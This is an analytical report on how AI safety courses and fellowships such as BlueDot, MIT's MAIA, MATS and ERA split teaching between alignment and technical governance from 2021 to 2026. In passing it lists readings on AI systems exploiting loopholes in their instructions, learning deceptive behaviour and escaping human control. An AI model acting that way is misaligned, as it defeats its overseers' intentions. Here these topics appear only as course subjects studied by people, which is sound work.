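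Securing model weights raises a different difficulty. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. The essay includes information security partly because thieves might deploy an unsafe model and partly because a developer who fears theft might rush to release its own model first. Both are good reasons to protect the weights, but they have little to do with whether a governance measure succeeds. A company would also protect its weights for commercial reasons.

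The case for including security is that most rules on AI apply to a known developer. A requirement to test a model before release, or to refuse certain requests, has little effect once someone else has the weights and can ignore it. On this argument, almost every other rule depends on good security, so the grid has a cell for preventing theft. Counting security as technical governance seems right for people who write security standards or design ways to prove that a company meets them. It is a stretch for someone who maintains a company's servers, even though her work might prevent more harm than theirs.

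Reuel and colleagues define technical governance much as the essay does, excluding work that directly improves the safety of AI systems unless it supports governance. Because the definition depends on purpose, two people can run the same experiment and only one of them be doing technical governance. For teaching, the skills matter more than the purpose. Someone who learned machine learning for alignment research already has much of what she needs to evaluate models and might switch without taking another course, but that training doesn't teach anyone to design a tamper-resistant chip. If training in technical governance was lacking, the gap was probably much wider for hardware than for evaluations.

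### What governments lacked

The case for treating this as a field of its own also rests on demand from governments. In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China with the technology needed to carry them out, and found gaps in all three places. The documents were the EU's AI Act, two texts from the Biden administration, and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media such as deepfakes.

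The most striking gap concerned compute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is highly capable if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and requires its developer to notify the European Commission. But in 2024 there was no method for verifying whether someone was training a large model, so the Commission would have had trouble finding a developer that didn't report itself. Amodo's pilot and the Berkeley workshop are attempts to build such a method, two years after the Act.

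Other gaps were about what the rules meant as well as the technology. The Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to have appropriate statistical properties and to be examined for possible biases, but researchers have no agreed way to turn fairness into a technical requirement. China's rules tell companies to prevent their recommendation systems from spreading negative information, but researchers can't guarantee that a model will always follow the values it was trained on. Engineers could improve the tools in both cases, but they couldn't settle what counts as fair or negative.

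The paper also raised concerns about staffing, citing figures that showed fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs in the United States went into government, while more than 65 per cent went to private companies. The figures come from a 2017 source, so they predate the current AI boom, and they don't show how many PhDs the government needed. The paper acknowledged that there was little empirical evidence on how well prepared governments were.

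In their example of what can go wrong, engineers at the US aviation regulator didn't fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. They wrongly classified it as low-risk, so it escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed, so expertise alone might not have prevented the mistake.

Relying on outside experts is also difficult, because the organisations that write technical standards depend heavily on the companies that will have to follow them, and there were few independent auditors to hire. The paper therefore encouraged machine learning researchers to join standards bodies, advise governments, take policy fellowships or found auditing firms. It also warned them about lower public-sector salaries and slower progress towards a permanent academic post. A course could do little about pay, though it could help with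 a lack of knowledge.

### Who would use the tools

A software engineer who had moved into AI policy strongly agreed with the 2022 essay that governance needed technical people, but objected that it listed tools without saying who would use them. A device that lets a regulator measure how much computing a company is doing could do the same for an authoritarian government. The engineer said the list also left out conflicts of interest and the legal problems that arise as soon as anyone uses a tool outside a company's voluntary scheme. The engineer wanted projects to say which organisations they would work with, and on which policy issues, before anyone built anything. Otherwise, the engineer warned, technical people risked serving other people's aims without asking whether those aims were good.

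The author replied that these considerations were important, and that the essay had left them out partly because its technical readers would have limited interest in governance questions. The author also assumed that these readers would already be inclined to think about the effects of their work, but admitted that this might be too optimistic.

This is a weak defence. If the aim is to bring engineers into governance, their lack of interest in governance questions is a reason to raise them. Reuel and colleagues did better in 2024, at least briefly. They warned that hardware built to monitor the largest AI projects could also be used to spy on people using chips for legitimate purposes, and that giving outsiders broad access to AI systems might conflict with keeping those systems secure. But they declined to judge which governance proposals were desirable, so a reader deciding whether to build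 a particular tool would have to look elsewhere.

The engineer also thought the essay had given too little space to advising. Because the subject was so new, much of the job was talking to people, explaining technical matters to those without the background, and learning about policymakers' constraints. Employers made a similar point in late 2025, when MATS Research, which runs an AI safety research fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Those who discussed governance said that many technically strong candidates didn't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. Only a minority of the interviews concerned governance, so the sample is small.

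The interviewees thought that much of this knowledge came only from working in or near government, and they recommended placing fellows with congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. An engineer whose course covered only chip design and model testing would still lack this knowledge.

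## What the course syllabuses covered and left out

The 2021 alignment course introduced computing power in its first week, as a way of estimating when AGI might arrive. Participants read a summary of a report on how much computation it would take to train neural networks as large as human brains. The report concluded that such training would probably be feasible within four decades, though the estimate was highly uncertain. Participants also read the AI pioneer Rich Sutton, who argued that general methods that exploit more computation work best in the end. The week's overview didn't discuss whether a government could count chips or limit who had them.

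Governance came in week 7, with four core texts. Allan Dafoe's overview presented AI governance largely as a field still to be built. Jesse Clifton treated it as a way to prevent failures of cooperation, Luke Muehlhauser identified useful work done so far, and Nick Bostrom compared inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, with some chance that one proves catastrophic. These texts gave reasons to care about governance and ways to think about it, but not enough for an engineer to know what to build.

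### The alignment course after 2021

Governance got less time in the 2022 version, in which Ngo split week 7 among governance, careers, and agent foundations (mathematical research on how to describe an AI system acting in the world). Only the Dafoe and Clifton texts remained in the core governance reading. They took 25 minutes each, compared with a little over two hours of reading for the 2021 week. Ngo noted that they dealt with strategy and field-building rather than with developing or carrying out specific policies, and he referred anyone who wanted to evaluate individual policies to the parallel governance track.

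Having a separate governance course is probably part of the reason the alignment course taught less governance, but interpretability had also grown. In 2021 it shared week 6 with agent foundations, and in 2022 it took the whole week, which pushed agent foundations into week 7.

Technical governance had a minor place in the 2022 syllabus. An optional reading covered the semiconductor supply chain, and discussion prompts covered how technical work could make governance easier or harder and when people with technical backgrounds should consider becoming regulators or policymakers. One suggested final project, meant to take at least ten hours, was to work out which capabilities an AI would need to threaten humanity's survival and write tests for whether current systems had them. This is a dangerous-capability evaluation, but Ngo listed it as an exploratory project, not as governance.

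BlueDot Impact enlarged the governance unit of its alignment course in 2023. *Unit 7* has six core readings that take an hour and 40 minutes in total. One is about verifying agreements on large training runs by monitoring computing power, and others cover how governments should monitor AI development, the policy levers available to them, and information security. An engineer who took only the alignment course that year would therefore have read about at least two of the main subjects of technical governance, for perhaps 15 minutes each. The unit's core and optional readings do not include the 2022 essay on technical work in governance.

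### The governance course of 2023

The first governance reading list is harder to find. The organisers later deleted it from their announcement, now titled *AI Governance Course*, because it was largely outdated. But a participant's copy of the list for the July to September 2023 round, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)* (2023), is complete, and its week on standards matches the one in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*.

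The first three weeks of the governance course covered AI and its dangers. Students began with the basics of machine learning, using an introduction by Ngo and two animated videos on neural networks that he had also set for newcomers on the alignment course. In week 2 they read an argument for more technical alignment research and a piece by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues about AI systems that exploit loopholes in their instructions, which alignment students also read in their second week. Week 3 covered why safety is hard to measure and how advanced AI might cause a catastrophe if its goals were wrong.

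By the listed reading times, these weeks took 260 of the governance course's 695 minutes, or more than a third. Governance took about 50 of roughly 650 minutes of core reading in the 2022 alignment course. Governance students therefore learned the alignment researchers' account of the danger, while alignment students learned rather little about institutions.

Alignment and governance students both learned that advanced AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, which counts against a strong version of the claim that the courses trained two communities with different pictures of the problem. The two groups then spent most of their time on different remedies. That could still lead them to disagree about what deserves money and attention, but it is a narrower difference. Alignment students also had the larger gap in their coursework.

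Weeks 4 to 6 of the governance course covered both rules for AI and the technology behind it. Week 4 had a primer on safety standards, a proposal for regulating the most advanced models, and two readings on testing models for dangerous capabilities, by Toby Shevlane and Beth Barnes. Week 5 was about non-proliferation, or keeping dangerous technology from spreading, and included a primer on AI chips and an introduction to compute governance by Lennart Heim. In week 6 students read Yonadav Shavit's paper on monitoring chips to verify compliance with rules on large training runs, and an overview of new cryptographic techniques.

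The governance course covered technical subjects by 2023. An engineer could have studied model testing, chip monitoring and cryptography in three consecutive weeks. But each subject got only one or two readings, enough for her to tell whether she liked it but far too little to prepare her to work on it. BlueDot Impact also grouped participants by policy expertise, so an engineer new to policy would probably have discussed Shavit's paper with other policy newcomers, who may not have understood chips.

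This course included the essay on technical work in governance, and TYPE III AUDIO recorded a narration of it for the course. In the 2023 list, the essay appears in week 8, between guides to careers in European policy and a piece on the talent that AI governance needs. That was a sensible place for career advice, but the essay would have been most useful to engineers deciding which course to take, and by week 8 its readers had already chosen governance.

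### Four courses side by side

The table lists four courses week by week. Notes in brackets show where the core material covers compute governance, evaluations, information security, forecasting or standards, and where one of these subjects appears only in recommended reading.

| Week | Alignment, 2021 | Governance, 2023 | Alignment, mid-2024 | MIT reading group, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Artificial general intelligence (forecasting) | Introduction to machine learning | AI and the years ahead | Current trajectory of AI (forecasting) |
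| 2 | Goals and misalignment | Potential catastrophic risks | What is AI alignment? | Rewards that miss what people intended |
| 3 | Threats and types of solution | Why safety is hard | Learning from human or AI feedback | Deception and unintended goals |
| 4 | Learning from humans | Standards and regulations (evaluations, standards) | Supervising more powerful models | Threat models |
| 5 | Breaking tasks into simpler ones | Non-proliferation (compute governance) | Robustness, unlearning and control | Control and supervision |
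| 6 | Interpretability and theory | International agreements (compute governance) | Interpretability | Interpretability and evaluations (evaluations) |
| 7 | Governance | Additional proposals | Technical governance approaches (evaluations) | Governance and liability (compute governance; information security as recommended reading) |
| 8 | Projects | Careers, with the essay on technical work | Contributing to AI safety | Research and careers |

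No syllabus in the table covers all five subjects. The alignment course and the MIT syllabus include forecasting. Students in the 2023 governance course encountered it mainly in extra readings, such as a review of arguments about explosive economic growth, for those who chose a field-building project. Standards are a core subject only in the governance course.

BlueDot made information security core reading in the governance unit of its 2023 alignment course. No core title in its 2023 governance course is about information security, though the week 8 essay covers it briefly. The governance course therefore had less on the subject than the alignment course, even though future regulators might one day have to write security requirements.

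### Technical governance gets a week

By March 2024, BlueDot Impact had replaced the alignment course's general governance week with a session called "Technical governance approaches". *Template Session Plan* (BlueDot Impact, 2024) lists it as the sixth of seven sessions. It became the seventh of eight that summer, when the organisers added a session on robustness and control. BlueDot Impact's unit list gives the week's question as how to measure and mitigate the risks of deploying AI models, which is mostly a question about evaluations.

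This change moved the alignment course further towards technical governance than any other. The organisers had evidently concluded that alignment students would get more from the part of governance closest to their own skills than from essays on strategy. It was still only one week, and that week's question did not cover chips.

The March 2024 alignment course again presented computing power as a trend to follow. *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, by Adam Jones (2024), who worked on the course at BlueDot, lists the four readings that participants liked least. They include a paper on how the computation used in machine learning has grown, rated 3.9 out of 5, and an article on the chip maker Nvidia, rated 3.7, which BlueDot dropped. Both scores are decent, but they fall below the core reading average of 4.35 and suggest that alignment students didn't find the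 hardware side of AI especially interesting as background.

The governance course was changing too, because by then there were laws to study. The 2023 course had mainly covered proposed rules. BlueDot Impact's *AI Governance (2024-2025)* has eight units, including one on how governments regulate AI today and one on governance inside the leading AI companies. *Unit 5*, the one on government regulation, includes a survey of regulation in 2024, a tracker of rules around the world, and an article on the California governor's veto of an AI safety bill.

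Some technical material lost its place in the core readings. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, a later unit on the tools of AI policy, lists the primer on safety standards as optional. Its core readings cover policy analysis, how society can become more resilient to AI, and the history of governing technology. Compute governance stayed in at least one version of the syllabus. BlueDot's five-day fast-track course used an adapted form of the main governance curriculum, and its unit on proposals, *Unit 5*, includes a text on computing power and another on if-then commitments, which are promises by a developer to take specific precautions if a model turns out to have particular dangerous capabilities. These commitments depend on tests, so governance students encountered evaluations as part of a policy idea.

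The governance course still covered alignment. The 2024 readings in BlueDot Impact's podcast include Jones's explanation of alignment and a textbook extract on rogue AIs.

AI Safety Fundamentals used the October 2024 page for its *AI Alignment Course* to direct policymakers interested in governance proposals to its governance course, and the page for its *AI Governance Course* to direct technical people interested in alignment research to the alignment course. This advice was reasonable, but it didn't cover a software engineer who wanted to learn how to test models for a regulator. Choosing between the two, she would probably have seen "technical background" and applied for the alignment course.

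Student groups elsewhere had the same choice. In October 2023 a resource page from the Centre for Effective Altruism listed the two curricula separately and described the governance one as preparation for research or policy work.

### Five layers of defence

In 2025 BlueDot tried to redesign its courses, starting from the problem they were meant to address. Because of OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, the staff had come to believe that their courses were not comprehensive enough for what was coming (BlueDot Impact, 2025). They interviewed more than 50 AI safety experts and read the published literature on strategy.

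The interviewers asked how soon AI could pose major risks, how costly it would be to control, how quickly dangerous capabilities would spread to bad actors, whether AI would help attackers more than defenders, and how much evidence governments would need before they acted. The answers led to very different strategies. People most worried about bad actors leaned towards central government control of AI training and use, while those most worried about concentrated power preferred decentralised development and a more resilient society.

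This disagreement doesn't match the split between the two courses. An alignment researcher and a lawyer could both fear concentrated power, and two lawyers could disagree about it. If these are the main differences in how experts see the problem, sorting beginners into technical and policy groups wouldn't have produced them. However, BlueDot reported only the range of views, not who held each one.

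BlueDot settled on defence in depth, an approach used in nuclear reactors, where several independent safeguards back each other up so that no single failure can cause a disaster. BlueDot sorted most AI safety work into five layers.

| Layer | Purpose | BlueDot's examples of the work | People it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop unsafe or hostile actors from building unacceptably dangerous systems | Compute governance, domestic regulation, treaties | Treaty negotiators, chip security experts, policy designers |
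| Detect | Find out what systems can do before they cause harm | Capability evaluations, interpretability, auditing | Interpretability researchers, capability evaluators, compliance auditors |
| Constrain | Keep capable systems under control | Alignment and control techniques, defence against attempts to bypass safeguards | Control engineers, alignment researchers, people who attack models to find flaws |
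| Withstand | Make society resilient to attacks that use AI | Stronger biosecurity and cybersecurity, crisis response | Biosecurity experts, cybersecurity specialists, crisis responders |
| Adapt | Manage the changes AI brings to society | Economic reform, new forms of governance | Economists, governance researchers, philosophers |

The layers group people across the old division between alignment and governance. Chip security experts share a layer with treaty negotiators, and interpretability researchers share one with compliance auditors. A curriculum based directly on this table might have included a course on prevention, in which a hardware engineer and a diplomat would read about the same treaty and each learn what the other needed.

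BlueDot instead planned a two-hour introduction for everyone, followed by four parallel foundational courses: AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs, AI Governance for policymakers, Defensive Engineering for people building resilient infrastructure, and Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers. Advanced courses on narrower problems would come later. The organisation acknowledged that its courses cut across the layers, and noted that every layer needs governance and that at least detection and constraint need technical safety.

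Teaching by profession makes practical sense because an economist and a control engineer can't easily follow the same course, and people can more easily tell that a course is for them if it is labelled "for policymakers" than "for people who want to prevent". But the plan served the people in the table's first row unevenly. A policy designer could take the governance course, while a chip security expert had no obvious option, since the technical course was for machine learning engineers and Defensive Engineering was about resilience. Advanced courses could have filled the gap, but BlueDot left the choice of their subjects to the specialists it was still hiring.

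### The courses in late 2026

By late 2026, BlueDot was accepting applications for versions of three of the planned courses. All were free and could be taken over a few intensive days or several weeks.

BlueDot Impact's technical course takes 30 hours over six units. BlueDot says it covers alignment and training with human feedback, interpretability, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its flaws), AI control, and scalable oversight (supervising models whose work is too complex for people to check unaided). After the summer of 2024, BlueDot considered dropping control but kept it. Participants had seen it as the less relevant part of the week it was taught, and there were few good readings.

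The 2025 BlueDot Impact course taught evaluations more as a skill. One participant's summary describes a unit on designing evaluations that measure a model's worst behaviour, along with METR's approach to testing other companies' models and Anthropic's responsible scaling policy. These are evaluations policy topics, and the core weeks of the 2021 alignment course covered nothing like them.

On the course page, BlueDot lists technical policy as one of the careers the course leads to, alongside AI companies and research fellowships. It says that government bodies such as the British AI Security Institute are hiring people who understand the systems they regulate, and that there are too few such people. But it also says that the course "builds the technical foundation; you bring it to the policy table". The five listed subjects don't include how a government works or what a regulator can legally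 demand. A participant who wanted to go into technical policy would have to learn this elsewhere, most likely from the governance course.

That course, Frontier AI Governance, takes about 40 hours and requires no technical qualification. BlueDot Impact lists "technical people exploring governance" first among its intended participants and promises to help them see how their skills could inform policy. The course covers policy on the most advanced AI rather than a company's internal rules for using it. Its examples come mostly from the United States, with some from Britain, the European Union, China and international bodies. BlueDot's description gives the number of units but not their topics, so it's unclear how much of the course is about chips or tests. The invitation to engineers is a change of emphasis from the 2024 websites, which directed them to alignment research, though BlueDot had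 already made a similar offer in 2023.

An engineer who took both courses would spend 70 hours on them, or 95 if she began with BlueDot Impact's 25-hour *AGI Strategy* course. That course covers where AI development is heading, what could go wrong and what people propose to do about it. It is meant partly for people going into technical safety or governance who want the strategic picture first, and BlueDot says it will help undecided participants work out which path suits them.

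BlueDot's arrangement is close to the shared-core design, except that the core is optional. BlueDot strongly recommends it to technical applicants, but asks governance applicants only for some familiarity with AI and its risks. If most engineers take the core and most policy people skip it, the engineers will spend those 25 hours with hardly any policy people. BlueDot doesn't publish how many people take each sequence.

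### One course for everyone at MIT

MAIA, the student group at MIT, always kept alignment and governance together in its introductory program. In spring 2026, it ran the program as an eight-week reading group with small sections and experienced teaching assistants. All participants read about both interpretability and export controls, which restrict the sale of certain goods to other countries.

The course is still a technical alignment course with one week on governance, as Ngo designed it. The governance week is week 7 of eight, where the Cambridge organisers also put it in 2021. Five of the other weeks cover technical research or the threats it is meant to address, so a beginner interested mainly in policy would study a good deal about how models learn deceptive behaviour before reaching anything a legislator could use.

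The content of that week has changed. The readings in MIT's *Week 7* begin with who should be liable when an AI system harms someone, and why existing tort law (the law on compensation for harm) has trouble with the question. They then turn to compute governance. Students should be able to explain how controlling chips helps governments see who is developing AI, influence who gets computing power, and enforce rules, and where the approach falls short. Students also look at whether American export controls have held back Chinese AI, and finish with a list of concrete practices that a regulator could adopt.

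Week 7 deals more with what governments actually do than the four texts of 2021 did. It follows the week on interpretability and evaluations, so students have just read about capability tests when they reach the rules that might require them. They could then ask whether those tests are good enough for a regulator to rely on. In the separate courses, this question would have come more naturally to alignment students, who were the least likely to be reading about regulators.

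The readings closest to hardware and security are further down the MIT list. A RAND report on protecting model weights and another on verifying international agreements are recommended readings, and a report on secure, governable chips is in the third category, further readings. MAIA doesn't assign work outside the weekly meetings, so probably few participants read them.

### From reading list to participant

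Jones found that optional readings in the March 2024 alignment course rarely had more than 20 readers each. He allowed that these readers might be the most committed participants, and that others might have read the texts without ticking them off. Even so, material that appeared only as optional reading probably reached few people. This includes the semiconductor supply chain in the 2022 alignment course, the standards primer in the later governance unit, and probably the MIT reports on security and verification.

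Putting governance near the end of a course also reduced its audience. In 2023 only about 44 per cent of alignment participants attended the last session before the projects, so perhaps half missed the governance unit. By March 2024 attendance had improved, and 75 per cent came to the session on technical governance.

Some of the discussion went beyond the readings. In the first session of the March 2024 alignment course, groups spent 45 minutes on a role-play. In the scenario, a secretive company is 24 hours from releasing an AI that can do many remote jobs. Outside the company, only the group knows, and it has to decide what to do. Later, the facilitator announces that North Korea has stolen the model's weights and is threatening to use them, and that world leaders want advice. In week 1, then, aspiring alignment researchers worked on a governance problem that also involved information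 security, five weeks before governance appeared in the reading lists.

Different groups could also take different lessons from the same week. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that only the governance session drew much specific comment in the summer of 2024. Some participants and a facilitator felt that the discussion had centred on the United States or had assumed that Russia was a bad actor.

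The same retrospective has the best evidence on what participants remembered. BlueDot interviewed many of them, spoke to several facilitators and looked at exercises and final projects. Most participants interviewed could recall the gist of the main alignment techniques, but the organisers were less happy with how well people understood why the techniques mattered. Jones wrote that participants commonly failed to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. Some facilitators thought the course wasn't clear enough about its focus on catastrophe.

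Participants in the alignment course seem to have learned the methods better than the reasons for them, which suggests that the course did not train a community with its own view of the problem. They might still have developed a shared view later, through jobs, colleagues or the alumni network. The evidence is also weak, since Jones calls the judgement subjective, and the interviews took place around the end of the course and covered only alignment students.

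Individual accounts are harder to generalise from. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who already knew some of the material wrote that the course had filled in whole areas of the field, including threat models and approaches to evaluation, but it was the interpretability unit that changed what the engineer was working on.

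## How fellowships divided their places

A course can cover a new subject by adding readings, but a research fellowship also needs someone to supervise the work. How fellowships divided their places between technical research and governance therefore depended partly on which researchers were willing to take a fellow. This was most obvious at MATS, which spent years looking for governance mentors.

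### MATS looks for governance mentors

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, and its first full-scale cohort was an alignment programme. According to MATS's *Summer 2022*, 31 fellows worked with seven mentors from organisations including OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups. They spent five weeks online and then eight weeks in Berkeley, California.

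Apparently in the winter of 2022–23, one of the organisers considered adding governance and concluded that a separate, smaller programme would be better. The organiser thought researchers probably develop more in a group with one dominant focus, that Berkeley was a long way from Washington, and that political scientists would need different advertising and seminars. Governance mentors might also take places from good alignment mentors in a cohort that was already large. Someone replied that companies around San Francisco make many of the important AI governance decisions, and that many governance projects need technical expertise.

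At the time, MATS expected applicants to know the material in the Cambridge alignment course but not the governance course.

MATS tried to recruit governance mentors. For the winter of 2022–23 it signed up Ngo and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, but neither took scholars past the initial training. Only one of the seven people it approached for the summer of 2023 was interested. Another attempt the following winter had little success. Before the next two programmes it asked 25 researchers in governance, policy and national security, and seven more expressed interest. An organiser suggested that other fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that some researchers might be avoiding a programme closely associated with alignment and the Berkeley scene around it.

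In its review of the winter 2023–24 cohort, which had 63 scholars (as MATS then called its fellows), MATS acknowledged that it had focused on technical research and left out governance, apart from occasional projects for policymakers, such as demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. It now thought governance could do a good deal to reduce risks from AI, and planned to have at least two technical governance mentors in the summer of 2024. MATS thought technical governance was the most natural kind for it to support, but it was also willing to support more conventional governance research. The summer's results would help it decide whether to continue.

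A reader who worked in AI policy thought this was too cautious. The reader argued that MATS chose the mentors and influenced the choice of fellows, so it could not treat the fellows' preference for jobs at AI companies as a given. The reader wanted a mix closer to that of the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, where two-thirds of that year's fellows would reportedly work on governance or technical governance. An organiser replied that MATS was limited by a shortage of mentors and would support more governance research if more good mentors were available.

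MATS picked its mentors first and let them choose their fellows, so the reader was right that selection shaped the fellows' interests. But if only seven of 25 researchers are interested, a programme can't change its balance quickly. The organiser also pointed out that MATS had long supported research that was indirectly useful for governance, including tests of dangerous capabilities under Beth Barnes. A fellow could therefore have learned one of the main skills of technical governance at MATS before it had any governance mentors.

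MATS expanded to about 90 scholars and 40 mentors in the summer of 2024. According to MATS, at least four of the mentors, or about one in ten, worked on governance.

The following year's call, *Apply to MATS 8.0*, accepted either technical research experience or a background suited to governance, such as having completed BlueDot's governance course. MATS still wanted everyone to understand AI safety research at the level of the alignment course, and accepted applicants who had not taken that course had to do so before training began. A policy researcher therefore had to learn the basics of alignment, but an alignment researcher could arrive without having studied governance, an imbalance also found in BlueDot's two reading lists.

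### From five tracks to seven

By 2026 MATS had a separate technical governance track. MATS's *Summer 2026* described its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Applicants could choose among Empirical, Policy and Strategy, Theory, Technical Governance, and Compute Infrastructure, according to Longterm Wiki's *MATS Summer 2026 Program*, a copy of the announcement saved on 20 March 2026. MATS also called the compute track "compute governance" in the announcement, so it may not have decided whether that track was mainly about computer systems or about rules for using them.

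The next cohort had seven tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy and Forecasting, Policy and Governance, Systems Security, Biosecurity, and Founding and Field-Building. It had no Technical Governance or Compute Infrastructure track. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, Biosecurity was running for the first time, as was Founding and Field-Building. MATS presumably regarded the other five as continuing or rearranging existing tracks, with Systems Security replacing Compute Infrastructure and Policy and Governance taking in most of Technical Governance.

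MATS did not explain the change when it announced the new tracks. The closest thing to an internal explanation is a set of 31 analyses of its selection process, which MATS (2026) completed on 10 May to inform the autumn round. Applications for that round opened two days later. In the analyses, MATS recommended changes to how it scored and sorted applicants but did not propose merging any tracks.

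MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* shows that reviewers had already used one scoring guide for applicants to Policy and Strategy and to Technical Governance, and that many people had applied to both. If the same reviewers were reading many of the same applications, MATS may have seen no need to keep two tracks. This is a guess, and MATS may have had other reasons, such as how its mentors preferred to describe their own work.

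### Where MATS put the work

The research continued under other headings. In MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, the guide to the winter 2027 tracks, Policy and Governance covers regulation, institutions and "the technical systems that make governance enforceable". That track had 12 streams. Systems Security had four, and its topics included protecting model weights and "physical-layer verification", which means checking what computers are doing through the equipment itself, for example by measuring network traffic or power use.

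Technical work made up a large part of the Policy and Governance track. In August 2026 MATS described eight of the track's streams, four of which fell largely within technical governance. One covered compute governance, including data-centre inspections, export controls and training spread across several sites. The other three covered verifying how people use computing power, AI auditing and evaluation standards, and evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities in ways that AI companies could act on. The remaining four streams covered subjects such as congressional oversight of a government that uses AI and the risk that military AI could escalate a conflict.

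The track as a whole looked for people who could reason and write clearly. MATS listed 13 fields that strong candidates had come from, including law, economics, philosophy, history and journalism. Computer science was the only engineering subject on the list. Fellows were to produce policy memos, comments on proposed regulations, technical specifications, comparative studies or academic papers.

MATS's *Systems Security* had stricter requirements. Applicants needed depth in systems or security work and fluency in at least one field such as cryptography, operating systems or chip hardware, while machine learning expertise was optional. One stream looked for information leaking through chips, network switches, power supplies and cooling equipment, which could help a spy steal secrets or an inspector check compliance. Another was helping to build a prototype data centre to Security Level 5,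 which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states and is the highest level in a scheme devised by the research organisation RAND.

MATS justified this track by arguing that the results of alignment research matter in practice only if nobody steals the model weights or tampers with the computing, and if others can audit the systems. Its list of intended readers included "policy actors" who want to enforce compute governance and export controls, alongside company security teams and hardware vendors. Some of the fellows' work would clearly be technical governance as Reuel and colleagues define it, although MATS grouped it with security.

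One stream, mentored by Anjay Friedman and Mauricio Baker, who wrote the 2025 study on verifying international agreements, appeared under both tracks. In May 2026 MATS's *Policy and Governance* described it as AI policy with an emphasis on technical governance. Possible projects ranged from verifying treaties to tracking job losses caused by AI. By August the stream covered only verification, specifically how to check that the use of computing power complies with policy.

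The stream called for analytical and writing skills, good research judgement and knowledge of the AI landscape, but not a background in hardware. Because it was listed under two tracks and MATS evaluated applicants separately for each, a policy analyst could probably get into the stream more easily through Policy and Governance, and a chip designer through Systems Security.

Most hands-on testing of models stayed in the Empirical track, along with interpretability, control and scalable oversight. That track had more than 30 streams in winter 2027. An engineer measuring dangerous capabilities would work mostly among alignment researchers, while one writing the standard for those measurements would work among people from policy. Even if they were working on the same test, whether they talked to each other would depend on the cohort's social life.

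### ERA's three streams

ERA, originally short for Existential Risk Alliance, had run a summer fellowship in Cambridge since 2021. It used to divide fellows by type of catastrophe, with projects on biosecurity, nuclear war, extreme climate change and AI, but in 2024 it narrowed its scope to AI. *Announcing the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2024* invited projects on the risks of malicious use, competition between AI developers, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. ERA did not ask applicants to choose a technical or a governance track. It wrote on its website that spring that fellows would work on "technical and/or governance measures".

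A year later ERA had three streams. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship 2025*, which had a deadline of 8 April 2025, listed Technical AI Safety, AI Governance and Technical AI Governance as focus areas, and an ERA job listing used the same names for its streams. ERA therefore made technical governance a separate stream between spring 2024 and spring 2025. It probably had fellows doing such work earlier, since the reader who criticised MATS in 2024 had already counted ERA's technical governance projects as a group.

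ERA kept the three streams in summer 2026 and in its call for winter 2027. In summer 2026 it also announced a separate fellowship on AI and biosecurity. According to ERA's *About the Fellowship*, Technical AI Governance covers compute governance, auditing, monitoring, verification built into hardware, and technical standards. ERA wants governance that does not "rely solely on trust or self-reporting". Fellows might work out how a regulator could identify models that cross a risk threshold, or how a cloud provider could confirm a claim about computing without exposing its customers' data.

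ERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* for winter 2027 listed about 30 to 35 fellows, typically 8 to 12 in each stream, though the balance could change with the quality of the applicants. Technical governance would therefore get about a third of the places. Fellows had ten weeks to produce work in a form that suited their project, such as a policy brief, technical report, audit or set of tests with its code.

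ERA's most important difference from MATS was how fellows found mentors. MATS chose the mentors first, and applicants competed for places in particular streams. ERA accepted fellows first, helped them work out a project, and then found a mentor with the right expertise from its network. ERA could therefore set aside places for technical governance before it had a full list of supervisors, whereas MATS needed enough mentors to fill a track before it could offer one.

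ERA's streams also overlapped. Its Technical stream included measuring dangerous capabilities, while its Technical AI Governance stream covered how regulators might use such measurements. Topics of interest in its Governance stream included policy options for a "security & verification backbone", which is close to the verification work in Technical AI Governance. The table compares where the two programmes put similar work for winter 2027.

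| Work | MATS | ERA |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring what models can do | Mainly Empirical | Technical |
| Auditing and technical standards | Policy and Governance | Technical AI Governance |
| Compute governance | Policy and Governance; enforcement technology in Systems Security | Technical AI Governance |
| Verifying the use of computing power | Policy and Governance; Systems Security | Technical AI Governance |
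| Protecting model weights | Systems Security | Not a named subject |
| Regulation and international cooperation | Policy and Governance | Governance |

### Programmes without an alignment track

Several fellowships offered only governance, so they did not need separate tracks. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford, ran three-month summer and winter fellowships. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024* was for people early in their careers or new to AI governance, and each fellow worked on a governance research project. The fellows came from a range of disciplines and levels of experience, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024 Wrap Up*. Some built on their earlier work, and others chose new subjects. An engineer could have applied, but would have had to see a technical project as governance research.

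GovAI later divided its places by the kind of work fellows wanted to do. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* was for projects other than traditional research, and welcomed people with experience in communications, advocacy, events, operations or fundraising, as well as researchers who wanted to change direction. This division has little to do with technical skill, since a computer scientist could write a paper on compute thresholds as a research fellow, or join the applied track and spend three months organising meetings between chip engineers and officials.

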